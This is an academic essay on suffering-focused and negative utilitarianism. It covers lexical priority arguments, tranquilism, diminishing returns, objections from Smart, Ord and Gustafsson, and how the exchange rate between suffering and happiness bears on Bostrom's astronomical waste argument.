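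Mogensen offers a more rigorous argument for lexical priority. It has two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
2. For any number of good lives, however good, enough lives that are almost worth living would outweigh them.

He also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that betterness is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. He then shows that a single tortured life outweighs any number of good ones.

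The proof starts by supposing that one tortured life is no worse than 1,000 almost-worthwhile lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 almost-worthwhile ones and, repeating this step, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion almost-worthwhile ones, which contradicts premise 1. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of almost-worthwhile lives. By premise 2, some number of almost-worthwhile lives outweighs all the good lives in any given population. One tortured life is worse than that number of almost-worthwhile lives, so it also outweighs the good lives.

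Mogensen shows that a weaker conclusion follows even if we don't assume that all populations are comparable. On this weaker conclusion, some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. Ten billion is a natural choice for that number, and it is small compared with the number of people who might live in the future.

Premise 2 is easier to give up. One could hold that some lives are so rich in autonomy or meaning that they justify any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. This avoids lexical priority for suffering by giving lexical priority to certain goods. Someone who dislikes all lexical priority would do better to reject premise 1 and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of torture. Classical utilitarians already believe this, as does anyone with a finite k. Mogensen's argument is therefore unlikely to persuade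 them, but it shows that people who find both premises obvious may not have realised what those premises imply.

### The debate on offsetting

Effective altruists argued about the same question in 2025 and 2026, usually asking whether happiness can "offset" all suffering. Defenders of a limit began by arguing that, contrary to what utilitarians often assume, we can add up welfare impartially and still hold that no amount of happiness makes up for some suffering. The threshold view does this by keeping one total for extreme suffering and another for everything else, and giving priority to the first.

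The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that rational preferences can be represented on a single numerical scale, doesn't rule out the view that nothing makes up for torture. The theorem assumes continuity, roughly that if an outcome lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between the other two is equally good. People who hold this view reject that assumption. So their view is coherent, though coherence alone isn't a reason to believe it.

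Defenders of giving suffering more weight ask you to imagine that you will live through every life in the world, one after another. You reason perfectly, know exactly what each experience is like, and care only about how your experiences feel. What is best for you is then what a hedonic utilitarian should want for the world. If you would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture no matter how much bliss you got in return, it seems that a utilitarian should also refuse to offset torture with happiness.

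Critics doubt that refusing to suffer in exchange for a billion years of bliss shows that no amount of bliss could outweigh the suffering. Most people who refuse would refuse a billion billion years just as firmly, although that is a billion times as much bliss. They probably can't imagine either amount. Their refusal is therefore equally good evidence that a finite amount of bliss, larger than anyone can grasp, would outweigh the suffering.

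Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, addresses a similar charge about comparing extreme suffering with vast amounts of mild discomfort. He replies that besides scope neglect, our tendency to ignore how many individuals a problem affects, we are prone to intensity neglect. If we can't imagine a trillion mild headaches, we can't really imagine being burned alive either. That seems right, and it means our intuitions could be wrong in either direction, but it doesn't help us decide between an enormous k and an infinite one.

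The dispute about small pains affects whether small pleasures can make up for torture. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, argues that dust specks in enough people's eyes are worse than torturing one person. Suppose that's true, and that a biscuit makes up for a speck. Then a world with one torture and enough biscuits is better than a world with the specks and the same biscuits, which is at least as good as a world with none of these things. So enough biscuits make up for torture. Anyone who denies this has to say either that the specks never add up to something worse than torture, or that a trade which is fine for each person becomes bad when enough people make it.

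Max Alexander raises a version of this dilemma in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*. If the limit depends only on the intensity of suffering, we should let any number of people suffer almost extremely to spare one person from extreme suffering. If it depends on the total instead, then once the world is close to the limit, preventing someone from stepping on a Lego brick matters more than bringing joy to billions. A defender of the lexical view replied in a comment that suffering just short of extreme may feel very different from extreme suffering. That depends partly on what such pain is like, which few people in the debate know from experience.

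One can reject the limit and still give suffering extra weight. Thomas Hurka's "Asymmetries in Value" (2010) defends a moderate position, on which a pain is a greater evil than an equally intense pleasure is a good. This fits a finite k. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) goes much further and gives priority to preventing suffering so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it and thinks no good could outweigh it. His appeal to the sufferer's judgement has some force, since she knows her pain better than anyone. But she may be unable to appreciate the happiness it is weighed against, just as someone at the height of bliss might be unable to appreciate how bad the suffering is.

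### Tranquilism

Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) gives a different reason to favour reducing suffering: happiness is only its absence. For Gloor, to suffer is to have a craving, which means consciously wanting one's present experience to be different. If someone has no cravings, her experience is perfect from her own point of view. Pleasure is useful because it drives out boredom, discomfort and the craving for more pleasure, but a calm mind without these is just as good. The Center on Long-Term Risk traces the idea to Buddhism and to Epicurus, who wrote that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us.

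Suppose 1,000 monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. You can't prevent this, but you could release a gas that would give them intense euphoria until then, without side effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects most people to find this a nice gesture of no great importance. By contrast, nobody would think it unimportant if 1,000 people in mild pain were put in agony for ten minutes.

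If we count the euphoria as 10 units of happiness per monk, the gas would produce 10,000 units. Someone who would rather cure one mild headache, counted as one unit of suffering, needs a k above 10,000 to justify that choice. A simpler explanation is that she thinks the euphoria adds nothing of value.

Another explanation could be that she dislikes drugging people without their consent, or is biased towards leaving things as they are. If the monks were already euphoric, would it be equally unimportant to return them to calm meditation? The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that this version makes the loss of euphoria look worse, but says the monks would still be perfectly fine.

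The weak point in tranquilism is the step from "nothing about this experience bothers her" to "nothing could make it better". Suppose a woman is lying in a hammock, entirely content, when a neighbour starts to sing beautifully. She hadn't wanted any music and wouldn't have missed it, but the song still seems to improve her afternoon.

A tranquilist can answer that the woman in the hammock wasn't quite as content as she thought. According to Gloor, experiences that we call neutral often contain slight dissatisfactions that we no longer notice, such as a tight shoe or a vague worry, and pleasure makes them disappear. This is plausible for many ordinary pleasures. But if the tranquilist infers a hidden craving every time a pleasure seems to add something, no example could count against the theory. The tranquilist could also insist that her afternoon was already perfect without the song, and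 that only an outside observer would rank the two afternoons. But the woman might well say afterwards that the song made hers better.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on Gloor's theory, tranquilism, says that the theory describes only the impulsive part of us, which lives from moment to moment. The reflective part cares about love, achievement and how one's life goes as a whole, and the essay leaves open how to combine the two.

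Full tranquilism leads to V = −S, the formula of strong negative utilitarianism. It doesn't imply that preventing torture takes priority over preventing any number of headaches, so a tranquilist could think that enough headaches are worse than torture. Someone persuaded only that euphoria matters little to a contented person has a reason to give suffering a high but finite weight k.

### Diminishing returns

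According to the last of the four arguments, happiness is good in itself, but each further addition matters less. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a civilisation of ten billion people who are as happy as possible and never suffer. We could make it a billion times larger, but then everyone would have a lot of mild suffering and a few moments of severe suffering, though their lives would still be worth living overall. Most people would probably keep the smaller civilisation. They don't seem to be indifferent to new happy lives, because many would be glad to double the population if everyone stayed equally happy. Perhaps they think that additional happiness matters less as the total grows. They don't think this about extreme suffering, since one more person in agony is just as bad however many there already are.

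A simple formula with this property is

V = 100H / (H + 100) − S.

The happiness term gets closer and closer to 100 as H grows but never reaches it, while suffering counts fully throughout. The exchange rate now depends on how much happiness there already is:

| Happiness already in the world (H) | Value of that happiness | Extra happiness needed per small unit of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
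| 100 | 50 | 4 |
| 900 | 90 | 100 |
| 9,900 | 99 | 10,000 |

The exchange rate between happiness and suffering is finite at every point, yet no amount of happiness can make the total positive once suffering passes 100 units. Someone who uses this formula would choose much as a classical utilitarian would in a small world, but almost as if suffering had lexical priority in a very large one. The argument is therefore especially relevant to space settlement, even for people who don't consider torture a special case.

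The example of the two civilisations is weak evidence for diminishing returns, though, because the larger population also has a lower quality of life, and people may prefer excellent lives to ordinary ones. Caviola and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing civilisations whose inhabitants were equally happy. But diminishing returns alone don't explain why their participants preferred the smaller of two very large civilisations, since someone who thinks extra happiness is worth less should still prefer some of it to none.

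Another problem is what counts as "already in the world". If happiness anywhere and at any time reduces the value of new happiness, we would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have a child. Mogensen quotes Parfit's objection that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". Happy aliens in another galaxy would matter in the same way.

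Under the formula, creating a very good life can also count as bad. If the world already contains 900 units of happiness, a new life with 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering adds only about 0.1 for the happiness and subtracts 1 for the suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that most people wouldn't want this result. It suggests that minor suffering within a happy life might never make the whole life negative, whereas a being who exists only for a few moments of suffering would always make the world worse. It offers no formula for this and says that we shouldn't demand a theory as neat as the ones philosophers like.

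In a conversation that the essay quotes, Karnofsky compares his morality to looking at a painting with some dirt on it. He would very much like someone to clean off the dirt. A larger painting might also be better, but he suspects that the gains would level off at some point. The comparison makes the view appealing, but a painting is good for the people who look at it, whereas a happy life is also good for the person living it, no matter how many others are happy.

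### Does evolution explain the asymmetry away?

All these arguments rely on intuitions about suffering, which evolution might have given us whether or not they are true. An animal caught by a predator can lose every chance of reproducing within seconds, and no meal or mating could benefit it as much as that harms it. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and to make pain seem more urgent. Critics argue that our feeling that suffering matters more is no evidence that it does, because we would have that feeling either way.

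A classical utilitarian can accept that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, whether or not evolution made them so. The evolutionary debunking argument threatens only the further belief that suffering deserves more weight than equally intense happiness.

The evolutionary argument against the badness of pain also applies to the value of pleasure. Evolution explains why we like sugar and sex, and we would presumably think pleasure good even if it weren't. A hedonist might reply that we know pleasure is good from how it feels, not from intuition. But someone in agony can say the same about the badness of pain, so direct experience protects both beliefs from the argument if it protects either.

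The comparison between them is more vulnerable, because no single experience tells us that a pain is three times as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. So I'd say — 

with some hesitation — that the debunking argument weakens the case for any particular k without casting special doubt on the badness of suffering.

Tranquilists can also appeal to evolution. An animal that stayed content after one good meal would starve, so selection would make contentment fade and cravings return. We would then chase pleasures and think them valuable even if they only quieted the cravings. Evolution would also give us a strong attachment to survival and to having children, which is a reason to be suspicious when a future full of people seems obviously wonderful.

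A successful debunking argument also does not make k = 1 the default. If someone sets aside her intuitions about how bad pain is compared with pleasure, she has no evidence left for either k = 3 or k = 1.

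## Objections: destroying the world, thresholds and trade-offs

R. N. Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism is still the best known. He argued that the theory would give a ruler with a weapon that could painlessly destroy the human race a duty to use it. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought a sincere negative utilitarian would have to regard him as the saviour of mankind.

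Smart applied the same reasoning to single murders. Most people have enough toothache and illness ahead of them to outweigh the brief pain of a stabbing, so a negative utilitarian has to say the victim benefits. Murder also causes grief and fear, but Smart thought mourning would be irrational on this view, and a state could prevent disorder by licensing painless killings. He argued that ordinary utilitarians can explain much better why such acts are wicked, since many of the victims would probably have had happy lives.

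### Killing everyone and replacing them

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that this explanation does not rule out killing people who could be replaced by happier beings. Suppose the world's future would hold 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering without intervention. A ruler could painlessly kill everyone and create new beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose future would hold 300 units of happiness and 150 of suffering. A classical utilitarian would say the ruler should do so, because happiness minus suffering would rise from 40 to 150. A negative utilitarian would rather leave us alone than replace us in this way, because suffering would rise from 60 to 150.

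Classical utilitarianism faces this objection even in a paradise without suffering, because it would require killing the inhabitants if that made room for slightly happier ones. It also implies that if the future will contain more suffering than happiness, a painless end for everyone is better than letting the world continue, as Smart's ruler believed.

Knutsson considers two standard defences. One is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. Negative utilitarians, too, have practical reasons to reject violence, and he sees no clear sign that killing everyone would be right more often under their theory than under classical utilitarianism. The other is that a good utilitarian develops a character that makes her incapable of mass murder. Knutsson thinks this fails for both theories, because the act could still be right according to the theory even if no decent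 person could bring herself to do it.

He finds the classical version worse because killing to prevent harm generally seems less objectionable than killing to create something good. His examples include putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to commit murder. But killing the animal ends its own agony, and the would-be murderer is the source of the danger. Most of the ruler's victims want to live and threaten nobody, so these examples do little to excuse the ruler.

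Knutsson's parallel therefore holds for killing. Neither theory gives people a right to go on living, so someone who objects to mass murder as such has a reason to reject both. The parallel does not hold for an empty world. Suppose an uninhabited planet could either stay empty or become home to a joyful civilisation in which one person once pricks a finger. Nobody has to be killed in either case. A classical utilitarian would choose the civilisation, while a strict negative utilitarian would leave the planet empty. Knutsson sets this kind of objection aside because his subject is violence, but it is the better test of the two theories.

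Some negative utilitarians answer that an empty planet is not tragic. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding recalls that he used to find the absence of sentient life tragic, mostly because he wanted to be consistent. He reasoned that since death is bad and merely reduces the amount of life, failing to create a happy life must be just as bad. He has since given up this view. A strict negative utilitarian must also believe that the empty planet is better than the joyful one, but one can agree with Vinding on this without believing that.

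### Lowering the pain one step at a time

People who hold a threshold view can choose the joyful planet, because a pricked finger is far below any sensible threshold. Their difficulty is the threshold itself. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with one headache as bad as brutal torture and counts it as 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches of 99,999 units each are surely worse than that, and 25 headaches of 99,998 units each are worse still. We can keep making the headaches one unit milder and multiplying the number of sufferers by five until we reach ordinary headaches of 100 units.

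| Step | Pain of each headache | Number of sufferers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 99,999 | 5 |
| 2 | 99,998 | 25 |
| 10 | 99,990 | 9,765,625 |
| 99,900 | 100 | a number with 69,828 digits |

If every step makes things worse, the last row is worse than the first, so enough ordinary headaches are worse than torture. The final number is so large only because each step multiplies by five, which makes the steps easy to accept. If pain simply adds up, 1,001 ordinary headaches would be enough to outweigh the torture.

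Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step. If they object that five sufferers are too few at that step, but a thousand or a trillion would be enough, we can use that number instead. So they must hold that, at some step, a group of headaches is at least as bad as *any* number of headaches one unit milder, even though the sufferers could barely notice the difference.

*Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* extends the sequence to happiness. Ord starts with a million people in agony, reduces the pain in small steps until each has only a pinprick, and then reduces the number of people to one. He assumes that a happy year would outweigh that one pinprick. He then adds happiness in small steps until it outweighs the agony of the million. To block this argument, one has to find a jump in value between two nearly equal pains, between some number of pinpricks and one more, or between two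 nearly equal amounts of good.

Some defenders accept a jump in badness at some threshold. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, by Vinding, cites J. Klocksiem for a sharp line between mere discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding adds that nearly every theory has such a line somewhere, since even a classical utilitarian thinks that one barely perceptible pain is worse than any number of neutral states. But neutral states aren't bad, so adding more of them doesn't make things worse. Pains just below the threshold are bad, so it is much harder to explain why no number of them could be as bad as one pain just above it.

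Others think the line is blurred, as it is with baldness, where losing one hair never makes a man bald, yet some men are bald. Vinding's reply to Ord for the Center for Reducing Suffering cites work by Knutsson that applies many-valued logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to sequences of this kind. If each of the 99,900 steps is 99.999% true, then in one standard system the shortfalls add up, and the chain guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 0.1% true. So every step can seem true even though the conclusion seems false.

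This is less useful to someone who has to act. Suppose a doctor must repeatedly choose which of two neighbouring groups in the sequence to treat. Unless she accepts the conclusion, she must at some point turn away a group five times as large as the one she treats, with almost the same pain. She could reply that the exact point is arbitrary, like the voting age, but that might not satisfy the patients she turned away.

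Having several thresholds doesn't help either. As Alexander notes in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a lexical view could recognise many types of suffering instead of two. This would divide the range from headache to torture into smaller steps, but at each threshold a tiny difference in severity would still outweigh any number of sufferers.

Vinding has another objection, that Ord assumes badness is a real number that adds up linearly. The headache sequence doesn't need this assumption. It only needs enough slightly milder headaches to be worse at each step, and "worse than" to be transitive. Still, giving up linear addition provides a more promising answer. Suppose each further sufferer matters less, so that the badness of n headaches of x units each is

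B = x · n / (n + 9).

One headache of 100,000 units then counts for 10,000, while any number of ordinary headaches counts for less than 100. The first steps of the sequence still hold. At the ninth step, almost two million people have headaches of 99,991 units, with a total badness of about 99,990.5. No number of headaches of 99,990 units can total more than 99,990, so the sequence stops there, even though neighbouring pains never differ greatly in badness. But once almost two million people have the headache, a billion more add less than half a unit, although the first sufferer added about 10,000. Many people who care about suffering would find that harder to accept than the conclusion this view avoids.

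### Ord's case and Vinding's reply

Ord argues separately that the stricter views, strong and lexical negative utilitarianism, are "devastatingly callous". He imagines a utopia that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Nobody would suffer, but the inhabitants would be left with only muzak and potatoes, Parfit's example of mild pleasures. A strong negative utilitarian would be indifferent to this loss. A lexical negative utilitarian would object to it, but would still impose it on everyone to spare one inhabitant a prick from a rose thorn, even if that inhabitant thought the scent of the rose was well worth the prick.

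Vinding thinks these examples exploit our attachment to the status quo. Words like "threat" and "losing" make us picture disappointed people, and muzak and potatoes sound tedious. He would rather start with no world and ask whether to create blissful people or perfectly untroubled ones. We could also start with the untroubled people and ask whether to give them intense bliss and a small pain, neither of which they want. These versions make the negative utilitarian seem less callous, since she takes nothing away from anyone. But many people would still create the blissful world, and she has to say that its bliss counts for nothing, or for less than a pinprick.

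Ord's main argument is that every form of negative utilitarianism can make everyone worse off. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, and the units measure how much each affects a person's own wellbeing. With an exchange rate of k = 3, the result is 10 − 15 = −5, so a negative-leaning utilitarian must oppose a trade that benefits everyone. The same problem arises at a lower k with other trades, such as 5 units of suffering for 7 of happiness at k = 1.5.

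Vinding doubts that people's everyday trades really accept suffering in exchange for happiness. Someone who goes to the gym may be avoiding ill health, and someone who runs to catch the start of a play may be avoiding embarrassment and regret. People also make trades that are bad for them, as smokers do, so the fact that they make a trade doesn't prove that it is good for them.

The negative-leaning utilitarian's best reply is to measure happiness and suffering by how intense they feel, and to count the extra weight of suffering as part of wellbeing itself. If suffering harms a person three times as much as equally intense happiness benefits her, then accepting 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 of happiness leaves her worse off. With wellbeing defined this way, he no longer opposes anything that is good for people.

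This answers Ord, but it makes k a claim about what is good for each person, and that person may disagree. If Maria knows exactly how the suffering and the happiness feel and still wants the trade, the theory implies that she is wrong about her own good. Vinding points out that classical utilitarians face the same problem when someone equally well informed turns the trade down. So the argument counts against applying any single exchange rate, including a rate of 1, to people who would choose different ones for themselves.

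Ord also thinks negative utilitarianism has absurd practical implications. He argues that if most lives contain more bad than good, the view implies that it is good when one's mother dies, other things being equal, and that governments should copy the healthcare of failed states such as North Korea. Vinding replies that other things are rarely equal, and that some negative utilitarians count the frustrated wish to live as bad in itself. He suggests Belgium and the Netherlands as better models for healthcare because they allow many pain-relieving drugs and voluntary euthanasia. He adds that a classical utilitarian would have to welcome the mother's death if enough isolated blissful beings replaced her.

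These are good reasons for negative utilitarians not to favour murder or bad hospitals. But those who count only felt suffering must still accept that a happy woman's painless death, considered by itself, is better than her living on with an occasional headache.

### Gustafsson's counterexamples

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, accepts that many familiar objections have counterparts for classical utilitarianism and so do little to help us choose between the two theories. He tries to find a case that has no counterpart. His main example gives the same people one of two futures:

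- A: Everyone has a century of pure bliss, followed by a pinprick.
- B: One person has a century of torture, and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain.

If the century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian who adds up all suffering must choose B once there are more than a trillion people. Yet A contains less torture, treats people more equally, and seems far better for every person.

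Vinding replies that lexical views which put torture above any number of pinpricks choose A. He also offers counterexamples to classical utilitarianism, including this one:

- C: Everyone has a century without pleasure or pain.
- D: One person has a century of torture. Everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure, and one tiny pleasure at the end.

In D, pleasure offsets torture and leaves a tiny net gain for everybody except one person, who endures a century of uncompensated torture. If there are enough people, the tiny gains together outweigh that torture, so a classical utilitarian must choose D. Vinding doubts that most people would want to live in D. He cites an informal survey of 99 people, about 45% of whom said they wouldn't endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of additional happy years.

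In a footnote, Gustafsson considers a similar case with tiny pains in place of the 50 years of torture. He argues that if the pleasures match the pains in intensity, the pleasures make up for the pains, and most people should be content with the trade. Vinding objects that this assumes what a classical utilitarian needs to prove.

In both examples, almost everyone gains slightly by the theory's own measure while one person endures a century of torture. Gustafsson's example requires us to believe that the others' century of bliss is worth nothing, and Vinding's that their 50 years of pleasure fully make up for their 50 years of torture. Both are hard to believe, and a negative-leaning utilitarian with k = 2 believes neither. She chooses A over B, because a century of bliss easily outweighs a pinprick that counts double, and C over D, because the pleasure can't outweigh torture that counts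 double. However, if we replace the bliss in A with a century of no feeling, both she and a classical utilitarian have to choose the torture to prevent enough pinpricks.

Gustafsson objects to lexical views with a different case, a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. Someone who gives lexical priority to avoiding severe pain must choose the second.

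Vinding answers that if the line runs between discomfort and genuine pain, everyone would suffer only a century of mild discomfort. But then a moment of pain hardly worse than discomfort would outweigh everybody's bliss, which is almost as hard to accept as Ord's rose thorn. Vinding also answers that the line may be blurred, so that there is no mildest severe pain. Gustafsson could then use one pain from each side of the blurred region. The two would differ noticeably, but the lexical view would still give everyone a century of the lesser pain to spare one person a moment of the greater.

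### Tiny risks of extreme suffering

Lexical priority has even stranger results when we don't know what will happen. Suppose someone ranks her options by the expected amount of extreme suffering and considers everything else only in a tie. She might cause a crash in which somebody burns if she drives to the beach, or start a fire if she stays at home. Unless the two risks are exactly equal, it makes no difference how much she would enjoy the beach, or even whether the trip would relieve her child's asthma. Almost every choice slightly changes the chance that someone will suffer agony, so ordinary happiness and suffering would hardly ever matter.

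A comment on the dust-speck essay by Bentham's Bulldog asks whether we would prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of excruciating pain for a tenth of a second. Someone who gives excruciating pain lexical priority must choose the ten years. If excruciating pain is instead a million times as bad as annoying pain, second for second, the gamble is as bad in expectation as 10<sup>−95</sup> seconds of annoying pain, compared with more than 300 million seconds in the ten years.

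Classical utilitarians also have trouble with tiny probabilities, because a large enough benefit can make up for a very low probability. But the benefit has to grow as the probability shrinks, whereas on the lexical view the same tenth of a second of suffering is enough however low the probability.

Some defenders accept this result. Others might prefer to ignore risks below a certain level, such as one in a billion. But a factory could have a million machines, each with a one in ten billion chance of burning a worker to death. Each risk is small enough to ignore, but the combined risk is about one in 10,000. Whether the owner should act would then depend on if she considers the machines separately or together.

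One could also give lexical priority only to extreme suffering that is fairly likely. But we can then lower the probability in small steps, as we lowered the pain of the headaches. If a 50% chance of torture is worse than any number of headaches and a one in a billion chance isn't, then somewhere in between, a tiny drop in probability must remove the priority.

### What a finite exchange rate avoids

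A negative-leaning utilitarian with a finite k avoids the jumps. She agrees that enough ordinary headaches are worse than torture, so she can accept every step of the sequence, and she gives tiny risks correspondingly little weight. Unless k is enormous, she would also choose the joyful planet with one pricked finger over the empty one. Ord's objection that she would make everyone worse off applies if k is a purely moral weight, but she can answer it as Vinding does, by giving suffering more weight in the measure of each person's wellbeing.

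She doesn't fully escape Smart's objection. An empty world scores 0 on her formula, H − kS, so it is better than an inhabited one whenever k is greater than H/S, the ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose humanity's future holds five units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Anyone with a k below 5 would want humanity to continue. That includes someone with a k of about 1.5, the average implied by Caviola and colleagues' participants for mild feelings. Someone with a k of 10 would prefer that humanity end painlessly.

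If k is very high, even lives that seem wonderful make the world worse. Suppose a man is awake for 960 minutes a day, happy for 959 of them and suffering for one, and that his suffering is as intense as his happiness. At k = 100 his day is worth 959 − 100 = 859, but at k = 1,000 it is worth 959 − 1,000 = −41. A planet full of people like him would then be worse than an empty one, and Smart's ruler would have a duty to use his weapon on them unless their survival prevented enough suffering elsewhere.

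## The astronomical waste argument and the weight of suffering

R. N. Smart's ruler had only the people on Earth to consider. If humanity goes on to settle space, far more lives, and far more happiness and suffering, depend on its survival. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated the number of these lives and concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk before everything else. This became one of the main arguments for longtermism. But it depends on the assumption that the extra lives would be worth living, which is less safe the more weight someone gives to suffering.

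### Counting the lost lives

The energy of most stars goes unused. An advanced civilisation could use it to support happy people, so Bostrom thinks that humanity loses a year's worth of possible lives for each year it delays settling space. Milan Cirkovic had estimated, from the rate at which entropy increases, that at least 10<sup>46</sup> possible human lives are lost in our supercluster of galaxies with each century of delay. Bostrom rejected this as a lower bound because no known technology could use all of that wasted energy, and he wanted an estimate that relied only on technologies with a strong case for their feasibility.

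He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that a planet-sized computer running on the power of one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. A human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second or fewer. The number of simulated human minds that could run at the same time is therefore

10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>.

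Bostrom thinks giving the simulated minds a realistic environment would take little extra computing power. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

Bostrom gives a second estimate for those who doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious. If 10<sup>10</sup> biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> of them, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. He says that the exact figures don't matter as long as they are huge. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, so if simulated minds count, almost everyone who could ever live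 would be simulated.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom thinks utilitarians should try to make technology safer rather than speed it up, even though many lives are lost with every second of delay. An existential catastrophe would take away nearly all of the future, while a delay takes away only the beginning.

Suppose a spacefaring civilisation would last for a billion years, with the same number of happy people throughout. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of those lives. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would gain 1% of them in expectation, so the two cancel out. Galaxies last for billions of years, which is why Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that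 reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

The argument also works for non-hedonists who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided that they don't discount someone's welfare because many others are happy too or because it lies in the future. Bostrom thinks both conditions can be relaxed somewhat, but the second can't be relaxed much. If welfare counts for 0.1% less each year, an endless future is worth only as much as 1,000 undiscounted years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about ten years.

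Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for person-affecting views, which count only the harm extinction does to people who exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, sudden extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each of about six billion lives (the population when he wrote). He considers this loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk is very important on this view but doesn't automatically come first.

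However, Bostrom thinks we should assume at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to benefit, thanks to advances in medicine or machine intelligence. The expected benefit to them could be astronomical if extra resources keep improving a life. He admits that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but future technology might offer billions of years of subjective life and greatly expanded minds.

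Speed then matters a great deal, because people die while they wait. Suppose 1% of those alive today die each year, and a ten-year delay would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 85%. A total utilitarian would welcome the delay. But for someone alive today, the chance of living to see space settled would fall from 80% to about 77%, so a person-affecting utilitarian might reject the delay.

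On this view the suffering of future people hardly matters either. Bostrom explains in a footnote that almost anything we do changes who will be born, so there are hardly any future people whom we could make better or worse off. Someone who accepts the asymmetry about creating people disagrees, because she counts new miserable lives but not new happy ones. That excludes most of the 10<sup>38</sup> lives, and the astronomical numbers then make settling space look worse to her, unless almost nobody there would be miserable.

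### The "weak assumption"

Bostrom explicitly assumes that the lives in question would be worthwhile. He calls this "a weak assumption", meaning that it requires us to accept little. People commonly suppose that most human lives are worthwhile even now, and a civilisation able to colonise the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimal conditions for a good life.

The second of these reasons concerns what such a civilisation could do, which is little evidence of what it would do. Rich countries could afford to keep every resident warm in winter, yet some residents still freeze. Bostrom also considers only human lives. The computers that run 10<sup>38</sup> human minds could run other kinds of minds too, perhaps for work or research, and possibly without anyone checking whether those minds had lives worth living.

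Even if the typical life is good, an enormous number of lives could be bad. If one life in a million were horrible, a settled supercluster would contain 10<sup>32</sup> horrible lives per century. A classical utilitarian would accept this outcome because the good lives outweigh the horrible ones. But she would then be relying on the total value of the lives, having given up the claim that they would all be worthwhile.

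Whether a life is worthwhile also depends on the exchange rate k. If k is high enough, even the life of someone who is glad to be alive can make the world worse, and Bostrom's assumption is no longer weak.

### When is survival worth it?

Suppose humanity survives with probability p, and extinction leaves behind no happiness and no suffering. Let E[H] and E[S] be the expected happiness and suffering *if* humanity survives. The expected value of the future is then p × (E[H] − k·E[S]), and reducing the risk of extinction by Δp is worth

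Δp × (E[H] − k·E[S]).

This is positive only if E[H] / E[S] is greater than k. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor state the same rule in words in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They write that preventing extinction is good by one's own values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's "normative exchange rate", their term for k.

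If the future were a trillion times larger, with the same mix of happiness and suffering, a trillion times as much would depend on survival, but survival would be good or bad for the same values of k. Bostrom's numbers therefore raise the stakes for everyone, but they don't determine whether a negative-leaning utilitarian should favor survival.

The ratio that matters is expected happiness divided by expected suffering, but it is easy to average the ratios of the possible futures instead. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, the other with 1 unit of happiness and 10 of suffering. Their ratios are 100 and 0.1, which average about 50. But the expected happiness is 50.5 and the expected suffering is 5.5, so the correct ratio is only about 9. Someone who weights suffering 20 times as heavily as happiness (k = 20) would wrongly conclude that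 survival is good if they averaged the ratios.

The ratio must also use the same units as k. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that estimates of the ratio seem meaningless without a specified exchange rate, and for its own discussion it assumes that extreme happiness is about as good as extreme suffering is bad. The true ratio is very uncertain.

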